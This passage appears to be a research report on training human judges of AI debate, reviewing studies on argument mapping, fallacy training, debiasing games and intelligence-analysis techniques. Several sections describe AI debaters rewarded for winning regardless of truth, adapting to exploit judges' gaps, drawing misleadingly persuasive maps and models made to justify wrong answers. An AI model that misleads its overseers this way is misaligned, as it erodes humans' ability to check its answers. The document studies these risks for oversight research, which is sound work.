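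Teaching people about argument structure has also had mixed effects on how they argue. *Improving argumentation quality on MOOC discussion forums* reports an experiment in which some learners on an online management course were taught to pick out claims, justifications and qualifications in a series of examples. Their own written arguments were no better afterwards than those of a randomly chosen comparison group. Viadero describes a more successful programme at a New York middle school, where pupils debated each other by instant message, mapped printed copies of the exchanges and studied a map of their final class debate. By the end of the year, they challenged their opponents and offered counter-arguments more often than pupils in an ordinary philosophy class. But they had spent much of that year arguing, so the maps may explain only a little of the difference. The comparison also did not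 test whether pupils could tell who had won a debate.

### Teaching evaluation directly

Lessons in evaluating arguments have worked better, at least for the skill they teach. Britt's team developed an hour-long web tutorial on the parts of an argument. Viadero reports that high-school students who took it were better at picking out flawed arguments and unsupported claims than students in another class with the same teacher, and that success rates were higher when students got immediate feedback. Britt had not yet shown that the skill lasted a month. A related training that her team published in 2009 also improved evaluation. It used only arguments with one claim and one reason, so students had little structure to find and could concentrate on whether the reason supported the claim.

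Von der Mühlen ran a second experiment with 27 students. The trained group learned what makes an argument plausible and studied five fallacies. They then worked through a text of 36 statements, ten of them flawed. Whenever they marked a statement as implausible, they had to explain the flaw and describe a sound version. Afterwards they detected flawed arguments better than a speed-reading group, though this advantage had disappeared four weeks later. Both groups still accepted nearly 90% of the sound arguments after training, so the trained group had not improved by rejecting everything.

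This training's effect on structure skill is unclear. Von der Mühlen writes that structure scores improved too, but the coefficient printed for that result is negative, which under the coding the thesis describes means that the trained group did worse. One of the two must be a mistake, so the experiment can't be used as evidence that learning to evaluate arguments also teaches structure.

The benefit of fallacy training can last at least a week. In *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news* (2023), Hruschka and Appel gave 58 students half an hour of reading and questions on five fallacies, and gave another 58 a similar lesson on fake news. For each fallacy, the first group learned two or three questions to ask about a suspect argument. Seven to ten days later, that group was better than the fake-news group at spotting and explaining fallacies.

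Their test contained 12 fallacious arguments and only three sound ones, and the sound ones did not count towards the score. Students who had become suspicious of everything would therefore have got full marks for spotting fallacies, though not for explaining them. Becoming more suspicious does not help the judge of a debate, who has to choose one side. On a separate task, telling real news from fake, the two groups did equally well. The study had no untrained group, so this could mean that both lessons helped or that neither did.

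A map could help a judge spot a straw man, one of the fallacies on Hruschka and Appel's list, in which a debater attacks a distorted version of what the opponent said. A judge who tries to attach the attack to a claim on the map will find that the opponent never made that claim. A map doesn't expose overgeneralisation in this way, because the weak reason still fits under the claim it is meant to support.

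### Teaching both skills to the same students

If structure and evaluation are separate skills, it makes sense to teach both. Psychologists in Germany tried this in an experiment published in 2023, with discouraging results. They offered two online lessons of 45 to 60 minutes alongside a university lecture course. One taught students to sort sentences into Toulmin's roles. The other taught them to judge whether reasons were relevant and complete, using 42 practice arguments, ten of which contained a fallacy.

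The experiment had a crossover design, in which everybody gets both treatments but in a different order. One group learned structure first and the other learned evaluation first, with random assignment deciding who was in which. A month later they swapped. All the students took both tests before the first lesson and straight after each lesson, so each lesson served as the active control for the other. The changes in their scores, in percentage points, were:

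| Group | Lesson | Change in structure score | Change in evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure first | Structure | +12.4 | −7.1 |
| Structure first | Evaluation, a month later | −19.6 | +13.8 |
| Evaluation first | Evaluation | −6.4 | +3.9 |
| Evaluation first | Structure, a month later | +4.7 | +0.9 |

In the group that learned structure first, each lesson raised the skill it taught, while the other skill fell. All four changes were statistically significant. In the group that learned evaluation first, none of the changes was statistically significant.

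The researchers interpret the falls as interference between the lessons. Students may not have realised that the two skills belong together, may have been unable to switch from one task to the other, or may have put their effort into the test that matched the lesson they had just taken. Any of these explanations would fit the 2004 experiment, in which a structure lesson stopped helping once students were reading to rebut. The concern is that a judge fresh from a lesson in structure may become absorbed in sorting claims and pay less attention to whether they are any good.

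Forgetting is a simpler explanation for the larger fall, however. The group lost the 19.6 points over a month, and von der Mühlen's students had also lost their gains after four weeks. Forgetting could account for the 12.4 points that the group had gained, and probably for more. The researchers used one version of the structure test at the start and a slightly harder one on both later occasions. In earlier use, students had averaged 69% on the first version and 64% on the second. Allowing for that difference, the first lesson may have improved the group's performance by about 17 points. If the students later forgot all of what they had learned, only two or three points of the fall could be due to interference.

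The 7.1-point fall in evaluation scores appeared immediately after the structure lesson, so forgetting can't explain it. But the fall amounts to only about one question on a 15-question test, and the group had at most 16 members.

The test was also unreliable. Researchers measure how consistent results are across a test's questions on a scale where 1 is perfect, and usually want at least 0.7. The evaluation test scored 0.54 in its first version and about 0.4 in its second. At that level, much of the difference between students' scores is noise. The researchers point out that scores in earlier work had been fairly stable over 13 months, with a correlation of 0.60, so the test may be better than these figures suggest. It is still poor at detecting a change of one question in a small group.

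Drop-out is a further problem, because only 29 of the 101 students who took the first tests finished the experiment. Those 29 had averaged 77% on the first evaluation test, while the students who left had averaged 67%. Ten of the test's 15 arguments were sound, so a student could have matched that lower average by accepting every argument. The students who left most needed the evaluation lesson, and the experiment can't show whether it would have helped them.

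Over the two lessons combined, about two hours of teaching, the structure scores of the students who stayed fell slightly, by about seven points in one group and two in the other. The harder version of the test could largely explain this. Their evaluation scores rose by about seven and five points, or roughly one question, and some of that small gain may have come from taking the test three times.

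The experiment suggests that people can learn either skill in an hour, and that learning one doesn't automatically improve the other. It is only weak evidence that learning to see structure makes people worse at evaluating arguments.

### Training in rational thinking

Evaluating arguments may depend less on knowing about arguments than on a general habit of stopping to think. *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students*, a paper presented at an education conference in April 2026, tested this with 149 students. Half took a short computer course on common biases and the difference between quick and deliberate thinking, with eight practice tasks. The others learned a reading strategy. Both groups took tests before and after the training, one week apart.

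The course raised scores for rational thinking by 0.46 standard deviations relative to the other group, but it made no difference to argument evaluation. Both groups improved on the argument evaluation test, perhaps because they had learned something from taking it the first time. Preliminary results from a second experiment, with 108 students and a different comparison task, were similar.

The null result is less surprising than it looks. At the start, students who were better at rational thinking were also better at evaluating arguments, but the correlation was only 0.30. Even if rational thinking were the whole cause of that link, a gain of 0.46 would be expected to improve evaluation by only

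0.46 × 0.30 ≈ 0.14

standard deviations. The margin of error in the first experiment was about 0.27 either way, so an effect of that size could easily have gone undetected. The experiments do show that a short course in rational thinking isn't an efficient way to produce good evaluators of arguments. The researchers recommend combining such training with explicit teaching about structure, evaluation and fallacies.

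### What a course for judges would have to teach

These experiments don't support the more hopeful estimate of how much mapping could help judges, which counted the debates where an intuition had misled them. Being able to see an argument's structure may be enough to keep judges from missing arguments. But a map would correct an intuition only if the judge also questioned whether the reason supports the claim, and people don't seem to start doing that just because they have learned to label the parts.

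A course would therefore need to teach trainees to evaluate arguments as well as map them. The simplest way to connect the two is to have trainees ask, for every line on the map, how much more likely the claim would be if the reason were true. Trainees could also learn the questions that Hruschka and Appel used for each fallacy, and rewrite bad arguments as sound ones, as von der Mühlen's students did. They would need practice on circular and irrelevant arguments as well as overgeneralisations, since skill with one kind may not extend to the others.

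Trainees should map an argument and look for its flaws in the same exercise. If students put their effort into whichever task they have just practised, a course that spends several weeks on mapping and then several on fallacies would encourage them to neglect one for the other. The Monash course came closer to what judges need when it had students map an argument and then answer a question about its flaw. Each exercise for judges could end with a verdict.

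The mix of good and bad arguments in training also matters. Trainees who see mostly fallacies may learn to distrust everything, while those who see mostly sound arguments can score well by accepting them all. Neither habit would have an advantage if the set contained about as many good arguments as bad ones and the score counted both good arguments rejected and bad arguments accepted.

An hour of training is unlikely to be enough. Von der Mühlen and colleagues concluded that lasting effects would probably require several sessions. Judges would also need occasional tests to show whether they had kept the skill and not just the confidence. The lessons should have judges answer questions and tell them at once whether they are right, as the more successful lessons did. *Can video lectures on enthymemes improve adult learners' critical thinking* (2024) describes an attempt to teach implicit premises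 by video lecture, and suggests that learners may need something more in-depth or interactive.

Finally, judges would have to learn to ask what is left of a side's case once they set aside a fallacy, as with B's outdated sign in the debate about the bridge. This matters because both sides in a debate may argue badly, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. None of these tests measures that skill, since test-takers see one argument at a time and judge only whether it is sound.

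## Does training in reasoning carry over to new subjects and real decisions?

A judge might learn to map and evaluate arguments on a course but use neither skill in a debate about enzymes six months later. Psychologists use the word "transfer" for training that improves performance on tasks people did not practise. Transfer is called near when those tasks are similar to the practised ones and far when they are different. The Princeton students' gains on law school questions count as transfer, because the test looked nothing like the philosophy they had been mapping. Yet lessons in argument structure did not improve students' ability to evaluate arguments, a closely related skill.

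Researchers have disagreed for more than a century about how far learning transfers to new tasks. Thorndike and Woodworth wrote in 1901 that getting better at one mental task need not improve performance on another, even a very similar one. In 1908 Judd took the opposite view, that any experience might generalise. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) argues that the dispute lasted so long because researchers were comparing different things. Barnett and Ceci find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but other important conditions remain untested. They think a single figure for the size of far transfer would be misleading.

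### How far a judge's skill would have to travel

Barnett and Ceci describe transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern what people carry over: the kind of skill, how the improvement shows up (in speed or accuracy, for instance), and how much people must remember, including whether they have to realise for themselves that the skill applies. The other six concern how the new situation differs from the training. For a judge who has taken a mapping course, the differences might be as follows:

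| Dimension | Mapping course | Judging AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Everyday topics or philosophy | Whatever the AI systems know better than the judge |
| Place | Classroom or computer room | Office or home |
| Time | Tests during the course or soon after | Verdicts months or years later |
| Purpose | Understanding a text, earning a grade | Deciding which answer is correct |
| Company | A partner or small group, with a teacher | Usually alone |
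| Medium | Short passages of prose, drawn as maps | Long exchanges between two sides, with a verdict and a stated confidence |

A debate programme could remove some of these differences by training judges individually, on its own software, with real transcripts. The difference in subject is harder to remove, since debate is meant for questions that judges can't answer themselves. The ability to identify an argument's structure may carry over to new subjects better than the ability to evaluate its reasons. A judge can see that one claim about an enzyme is offered as a reason for another without knowing any biochemistry, but may need some biochemistry to tell whether the reason is good.

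Students' purpose in reading could matter too, since the tutorial Britt and her colleagues tested in 2004 did not help those who were reading to rebut an argument.

Judges of AI debate also face debaters that try to mislead them, a difficulty the nine dimensions don't cover. The author of a textbook exercise gains nothing when a student gets it wrong, but an AI debater trained on judges' verdicts is rewarded whenever it wins, whichever side it argues. If judges learn to catch one kind of bad inference, debaters that rely on other kinds will win more often, and further training will reinforce those other kinds. The arguments judges face could therefore become less like the ones they practised on.

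### Skills that stay where people learned them

The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a student who learned to remember long strings of digits through a huge amount of practice. When researchers tested him with letters, he could remember only about seven.

Professional skills can be just as narrow. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, cite research showing that weather forecasters are well calibrated about the chance of rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like untrained patients, change their preference between the same two treatments depending on whether they see survival rates or death rates. Philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as other academics. Like the forecasters, debate judges who learn to state accurate confidence on one subject may not do so on another.

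One explanation is that people don't notice when their knowledge applies. *Transfer*, a review of research for biology teachers, describes students who have learned a concept but fail to recognise it in a new context until a teacher prompts them.

Some of the better evidence that training carries over comes from statistics. Morewedge and colleagues cite 1987 work by Nisbett and others, which found that courses in statistics, and graduate training in psychology and medicine, led people to use statistical and logical rules more often on everyday problems. However, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports that in early research, training reliably improved reasoning in the subject it covered but often failed to generalise unless it was extensive or the trainees knew they were being tested. The second exception is encouraging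 for AI debate, because judges always know that their job is to evaluate arguments.

### An hour of training against bias

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single short training session could have broad and lasting effects. In their first experiment, which assigned participants at random, 160 people played a computer game and 83 watched a video. Both covered three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already thinks.

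The 30-minute video explained the biases and gave advice on avoiding them. In the game, which took about an hour, players searched for a missing neighbour and faced decisions designed to bring out the biases. After each of three levels, they saw how biased their decisions had been and did practice problems with immediate feedback.

Confirmation bias fell by 1.09 standard deviations among the players and 0.38 among the viewers. Eight weeks later, it was still 0.58 standard deviations below its starting level among the players who took the follow-up test, and 0.26 below among the viewers.

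The benefit of the game seems to have spread beyond the problems players practised. The test included six kinds of problem that bring out confirmation bias, and the game taught three of them. Straight after the game, players had improved by almost the same amount on the kinds it taught (0.78) and the kinds it didn't (0.79). After eight weeks, the improvements were 0.24 on the taught kinds and 0.65 on the others. The larger lasting improvement on untaught problems is surprising, but the two did not differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

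The training's true effect is probably smaller than these numbers. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests before. The comparison between game and video avoids that problem, but the game took twice as long, so its advantage may not be due to feedback and practice. The advantage was also much smaller in the second experiment, on three other biases, where overall bias had fallen after 12 weeks by 1.16 standard deviations among players and 1.07 among viewers.

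In both experiments, the viewers were better than the players at identifying biases immediately after training, even though the players showed less bias overall. Similarly, a judge who can name fallacies may still be misled by them.

### From a detective game to a business decision

People in these experiments knew they were taking part in research on decisions. Critics of such training argue that people correct their biases only when something reminds them to. Sellier and colleagues used the same game to test this objection with graduate business students at HEC Paris.

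In one of their regular courses, the students had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race or withdraw. The story and the possible winnings favour racing. The data show that the engine is almost certain to fail at that day's low temperature, but students can see this only by comparing two graphs drawn to different scales. One shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and the other shows races without a failure. The first graph looks inconclusive alone, so a student who wants to race can easily stop without comparing it with the second.

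The school had separately offered the students a session of the game. Because of the timetable, 182 of the 290 students in the analysis had played it before they got the racing case, and 108 had not. Different staff ran the two, and nobody told the students that they were connected. Racing was the wrong choice, and 72.2% of the untrained students and 58.8% of the trained students made it. The original article calls this a 29% reduction, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%, which is correct:

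(72.2 − 58.8) / 72.2 ≈ 0.19.

The gap of 13 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points. Most of the trained students still got the decision wrong.

Students had chosen their own sessions, so those who trained early might already have been better at making decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that the result held when they adjusted for grades and for scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. It also held among the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case, where 48.0% of the trained students and 72.7% of the untrained ones chose to race.

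It is less clear how long the benefit lasted. Of the students who had played the game up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played it about six or seven weeks earlier. That difference could easily be chance. But the second group had only 57 students, and its difference from the untrained students could also be chance.

The students also wrote down their reasons, and the trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more against it. If those reasons reflect how they decided, the training made them less inclined to keep adding support for the obvious answer, but not much better at finding objections. That might suit a judge, because in a debate the opponent supplies the objections.

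However, students who had merely become more cautious would also have withdrawn from the race. Trained students were about four percentage points less confident in their decisions. This drop in confidence did not account for the effect on their choices, but confidence is only a rough measure of caution. Caution doesn't favour either answer in a debate, so the training would help a judge only if it had improved reasoning itself.

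### Analysts and their structured techniques

Intelligence analysts, like debate judges, choose between rival explanations, often using evidence that they can't check and that somebody may have planted. After intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons, a 2004 law required American agencies to use structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for working through a problem.

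The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), developed by Richards Heuer of the CIA, is one of the best-known techniques for intelligence analysis. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count toward a hypothesis's score. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so ACH ranks B as more likely even though A has far more support.

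*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the technique (ACH) on 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of training in ACH and then used it on a problem. The others used whatever method they liked.

The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 features, such as being under 40 or speaking a particular language. Judged on the features alone, the man is slightly more likely to be an Acanda than a Conda, by a ratio of about 1.09 to 1. But only 5% of the population are Acanda, while 30% are Conda. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, combines the two facts by multiplying them:

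(0.05 / 0.30) × 1.09 ≈ 0.18.

The man is therefore more than five times as likely to be a Conda as an Acanda. If the features are independent within each tribe, Conda is the most likely of the four tribes, with a probability of 46%.

Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). ACH has no step for considering how common each possibility is, and the technique seems to have led analysts to neglect this information, which they needed. Only three trained analysts used it, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones.

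Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave. The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it, compared with 0.33 for random numbers. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a small benefit (0.02) to a larger harm (0.11). Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained group.

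The training did make analysts much better at rating how useful each feature was for identifying the tribe. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 for analysts without the training. But the trained analysts who rated the features best were no more accurate at identifying the tribe. They had learned how to recognise good evidence but not how to combine it into a better answer, and a judge who draws excellent argument maps could have the same problem.

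Only five of the 25 analysts followed ACH's rule of counting just the negative ratings, and nine reached conclusions that did not match their own tables. Supporters of ACH could reply that the analysts did not really use it, but the counting rule is one of the technique's worst features, so following it more closely might not have helped.

The trial was small, and its artificial problem gave exact figures that analysts rarely have. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, with more realistic evidence, such as reports from informants of doubtful reliability. Participants judged whether graffiti was by a gang member or a street artist. Those who used ACH were no more consistent in their probabilities than those who used no technique. The cases had no known correct answers, so the experiment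 couldn't measure accuracy.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence. Mapping could lead to the same mistake, for example if one careless engineer is the source of all three claims about the bridge.

Argument mapping avoids ACH's most obvious flaw, because a map records support as well as objections. Dhami and colleagues describe a version of ACH meant to combine the two approaches by asking users to state their premises and answer critical questions about them. In a study of 20 students, those who used this version made their assumptions more explicit than those who used ordinary ACH, but it was unclear whether their conclusions were more accurate.

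But an argument map, like an ACH table, has no obvious place for what the judge knew beforehand. If an AI system has been right about similar questions nine times out of ten, that is a reason to favour its answer, but the debaters might not mention it. A course for judges would have to teach them to take such information into account.

Some training has made analysts more consistent. Karvetski and Mandel report a 2015 study in which analysts gave probabilities for two alternatives and then chose between them. At first, only 53% chose the alternative they had called more probable every time, across eight problems. After a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did. This is near transfer at best, but it suggests that ACH failed partly because of the technique itself, and that its failure doesn't prove analysts can't learn.

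### Reasoning together on a platform

IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, later funded a programme called CREATE to find better techniques. It ran until February 2020 and supported four university teams that built software for groups. Three of the systems, SWARM, BARD and TRACE, are based on quite different ideas about how much structure people need.

The SWARM platform came from the University of Melbourne, where van Gelder had earlier developed his mapping courses. Groups use it to discuss a problem online, draft competing analyses and turn the best into a report. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on SWARM with reports the same analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods. According to the abstract, the SWARM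 reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher, which is far larger than any advantage mapping courses have shown over other training. The score measured how well reasoned the reports were, not whether their conclusions were true.

Users of BARD, a program from Monash University, draw a network of causes and effects and enter a probability for each link. The program then calculates what follows from those probabilities. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) reports a five-week trial with 256 people. Teams of six to nine used BARD after two hours of online training, while people in the comparison group worked alone with ordinary office software. The teams scored between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations higher on each problem.

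Much of that gap may come from comparing teams with individuals. In an earlier experiment where everyone worked alone, BARD's advantage was 0.8. The researchers had also chosen problems that suited the method and supplied the correct probabilities. The researchers compare BARD to a calculator, which gives the right answer if people enter the right numbers. A debate judge rarely has the right numbers, as the example of the invented flood at the bridge showed.

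TRACE, from Syracuse University, took a looser approach, and its researchers concluded that support for flexible reasoning may help analysts more than a technique with a fixed order of steps. This is a reason not to require judges to go through every stage of mapping on every debate. IARPA had planned to test all four systems independently, but so many volunteers dropped out that the trial ended early without usable results.

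People had the software in front of them during the SWARM and BARD tests, so those results also aren't really evidence of transfer. The racing case, by contrast, shows what people remember without a tool. A debate programme could train judges to remember the method or give them a tool, which would at least spare them from having to remember it.

Most research on analysts concerns how they reach their own conclusions, whereas a debate judge evaluates someone else's. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* examines how well people rate finished intelligence reports against official American standards. It argues that even novices' ratings agree at least moderately with experts', and that training may substantially improve this agreement. This is encouraging for evaluation skill, although experts can also be impressed by a well-argued report that turns out to be wrong.

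### Which conditions for transfer AI debate can meet

Debate gives judges a clearer cue to use their training than most real decisions do. Business students facing a racing case have no reason to think of a detective game, but a judge who opens a transcript knows that it contains rival arguments and that at least one may be misleading. The software can also prompt judges to map the arguments or check whether each reason supports its claim. These prompts remind judges to look for flaws without telling them where the flaws are.

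Morewedge and colleagues think that personal feedback and practice made their game more effective than the video, though they say that more research is needed. Designers can give judges both by having them practise on questions with known answers. Later, they could mix some questions of this kind in with the real ones to check whether judges were keeping their skill, provided that neither judges nor debaters could tell which were which.

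Sellier and colleagues suggest that transfer may be easier when people learn a strategy in general terms and then practise it on different kinds of problem. A course that used only debates about short stories might therefore not carry over to other subjects, however many debates it included. Judges would need practice on several subjects, with some claims they could verify and some they couldn't. The course should also use several AI models as debaters, because judges who saw only one might learn to treat its quirks as signs of dishonesty.

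Designers can meet these conditions during training, but they can't keep the debaters the same afterwards. The racing case and the problem of the four tribes were fixed, whereas debaters could adapt to exploit whatever the judges had failed to learn. To find out whether judges' skills hold up against debaters that adapt, researchers would have to train the debaters against the trained judges and then test those judges again.

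## Is it enough to give an untrained judge a ready-made map?

A judge who is given a finished map doesn't have to remember how to draw one, which removes part of the transfer problem. If untrained judges did well with such maps, a debate programme could skip the training course and have software map every debate.

Evidence about mapping courses can't answer this question, because a judge who reads someone else's map has neither learned to map nor worked through the debate to make one. Learning to map may improve people's reasoning even when they have no map available. Mapping a debate requires going through it claim by claim, which may help even if the resulting map is poor.

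### AI reasoning as a map or as text

Wang and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on reading maps of AI reasoning. They randomly assigned 204 Americans, recruited online, to read the reasoning as a map or as text, and to work on verbal or visual problems. In an easy verbal problem, participants read a timetable of somebody's day and worked out when that person could have gone to the park. In the hard ones, they put seven objects in order or tracked seven objects through a series of swaps. In the visual problems, they chose the picture that completed a pattern of shapes.

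Each participant did 15 problems. For each one, they answered alone, then read the AI system's reasoning and answered again. In five problems, the reasoning ended in a wrong answer. The researchers produced this reasoning by having a model justify a wrong answer picked at random, much as a consultant in the debate experiments defends an assigned answer.

The model produced each map, and the researchers generated the text version from it, so both had the same content. The text had headings and bullet points. Each box on the map held a few words, and readers could open the full sentence or hide branches. The table gives the difference maps made, in percentage points.

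| Outcome | Verbal problems | Hard verbal problems | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong reasoning (over-trust) | −14 | −20 | No significant change |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | +13 | +18 | −23 |
| Rejected correct reasoning | No significant change | No significant change | +19 |
| Accepted or rejected the reasoning correctly, overall | No significant change | +6 (p = 0.064) | −17 |

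Maps helped with hard verbal problems but made no difference on easy ones. Each verbal estimate in the first two rows has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the true benefit could be slight or very large.

The overall gain on hard verbal problems is much smaller than the fall in over-trust, partly because the reasoning was wrong in only four of the ten. Map readers also seem to have rejected slightly more correct reasoning. If u is that increase in percentage points, then

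0.4 × 19.9 − 0.6 × u = 5.7,

which gives a u of about 4. An increase that small could be chance. If it is real, the value of a map depends on how often the AI system is wrong. With wrong reasoning half the time, as in consultancy, the same two effects would make about eight more decisions in every hundred correct. With wrong reasoning one time in ten, they would make about one more decision in a hundred incorrect.

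People who enjoy effortful thinking gained most from the maps. Wang and colleagues measured this trait with four survey questions, such as whether participants preferred complex problems to simple ones. On verbal problems, maps cut over-trust by about 20 points among high scorers and made no reliable difference among low scorers. But high scorers also became more likely to reject correct reasoning when they saw it as a map, so some of the drop in over-trust may be due to general suspicion.

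Participants gave lower ratings to the format that helped them more. In the verbal condition, where maps helped, map readers rated their satisfaction 0.76 points lower than text readers did on seven-point scales, and usability 0.72 points lower. In the visual condition, map readers did worse than text readers but were more satisfied. A debate programme that chose its format based on judges' preferences would probably choose the less effective one.

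Wang and colleagues attribute the visual result to a mismatch between maps made of words and problems that people solve by looking. Map readers spent 28 seconds on each visual problem, compared with 37 for text readers, and the researchers suspect that the neat structure made people feel they understood the reasoning without checking it. That would explain why people followed wrong reasoning, but most of the damage came from people rejecting correct reasoning. Those who did may have found the maps hard to connect with the pictures. Judges of a debate about a photograph or a medical scan could have the same difficulty.

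The verbal result is encouraging for judges, with two large reservations. First, participants saw a single line of reasoning, not a debate. A map might help less in a debate, because an opponent already points out flaws, or it might help more, because there is more to keep track of. Second, the puzzles contained every fact participants needed, so they could check any box they doubted against the question, whereas a judge has no way to check a claim like the flood at the bridge.

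### Remembering an argument and understanding it

The memory experiments by Dwyer and colleagues are less encouraging. Maps did not improve understanding, which was tested with a task close to a judge's. Students saw 12 statements from the argument they had studied and said whether each one supported or opposed its main claim, that computers can think. Guessing would average six. In two experiments, every group averaged between about 6.5 and 7.5, whether it had read a map or prose. In the second, with 131 students, prose readers averaged 7.2 and map readers 6.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

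This is surprising, since the maps marked reasons in green and objections in red. But a box's colour shows only whether it supports or opposes the claim directly above it. An objection to an objection supports the main claim, so a reader has to trace the line upwards to see which side a box is on. The students also had to answer from memory, while a judge with the map in view would not have to. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that beginners may need some training in analysing arguments with maps before maps improve more than their recall.

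Even the improvement in recall faded within a week. In a third experiment, students who had read a map of 30 claims about the causes of aggression scored 10.8 out of 24 immediately afterwards, compared with 7.8 for those who had read prose. A week later the scores were 7.6 and 6.3, and the advantage across both sizes of map and text was no longer significant.

In a fourth study, students read a text and then completed a partly finished map, completed a partly finished outline, or wrote a summary. The map group recalled the most (9.4), but not significantly more than the outline group (7.8), and both recalled more than the summary group (4.8). An indented list might therefore help a judge about as much as a map.

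A later experiment also suggests that the benefit may not come from the graph itself. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Some saw ordinary text, while others saw the steps as a graph of quantities and operations, highlighted text they could step through, or lines of simple code. Students with the graph judged 85.6% of solutions correctly, compared with 82.5% for code, 80.6% for highlighted text and 73.5% for ordinary text. All three new formats beat ordinary text, but they did not differ significantly from one another. They shared features unrelated to graphs, including a summary of the problem beside the solution and a separate colour for each quantity.

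Those percentages exaggerate how well the students did, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. Finding the faulty step is a better measure, because simply assuming that solutions are wrong doesn't help with it. Students with the graph found the faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for students with ordinary text.

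Asking people whether they trust a display can't replace such tests. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, 2025) reports that an interactive graph of a model's reasoning substantially increased users' trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the reasoning is sound.

### Maps with an opponent

In an experiment, the research organisation Ought (2020) gave judges ready-made maps containing both arguments and rebuttals. The maps were about film reviews by Roger Ebert that the judges could not read. One expert made a true or false claim about a review and supported it with a tree of smaller claims, which were backed by quotations. A second expert attached quotations that undermined each step.

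Each judge saw only one step of a tree, with its rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given the support offered. Ought accepted the main claim only if the combined estimates for every step were high enough. The test therefore showed whether people can check the separate steps of a map, but gave no evidence on whether seeing the whole map helps.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the fullest trees, Ought classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, but only after choosing the most favourable way to combine the judges' estimates. Other reasonable methods gave 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, giving most false claims more than a 50% chance of being true.

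Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted in one of the less favourable settings, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the reviewer stressed the film's view of Chinese history and its criticism of communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading. None of these establishes that the reviewer was glad about the political statement, though together they look convincing. The reviewer was actually pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread.

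Missing support is hard to see on a map because readers look at the boxes that are there. Ought's rules made it harder still, because rebuttals had to be quotations and there is no passage to quote when support is missing. Debaters who write freely could point out the gap. Ought also proposed better instructions and training for judges, which implies that the tree was not enough by itself.

### Who should draw the map

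Judges who drew the map themselves would know the transcript well, but drawing takes time away from reading. One participant interviewed for *GraphTide* (2026), a system that adds diagrams to difficult texts, reported spending more time on how to draw the branches of a mind map than on reading. Untrained judges would also make the beginner's mistakes that mapping courses are meant to correct.

Debaters know their own arguments best, but they have a reason to draw maps that favor their side. Carro and colleagues told their AI debaters that winning was the primary objective and forbade them to concede. A debater with those instructions could draw each of its weak reasons on a separate line, so that they looked like independent support, and place the opponent's best objection where the judge might overlook it. If training rewards debaters for winning, they will learn to draw persuasive maps,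 whether or not they are accurate.

A separate AI model with no stake in the verdict could make the map instead. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, built a system that turns prose into a map. They found that language models still struggle to do this in one pass, because the models lose track of the overall structure and an argument can have several defensible maps. Their system instead takes many small steps. It lists the claims, merges those that overlap, rewrites them clearly and picks out the conclusion. Then it looks for claims that support or attack the conclusion, and repeats this for each of those claims. Finally, it separates co-premises from independent reasons and adds implicit premises.

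If a model makes the map, the judge has to trust an AI system's account of the debate, which partly restores the problem that debate was meant to solve. Letting each debater object to the map before the judge sees it could provide a safeguard, since a debater whose best point is missing has a strong reason to complain. The judge would then have to settle disputes about the map as well as about the question, so it would help to limit objections to claims that are missing, misquoted or attached in the wrong place.

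### How a tidy map can mislead

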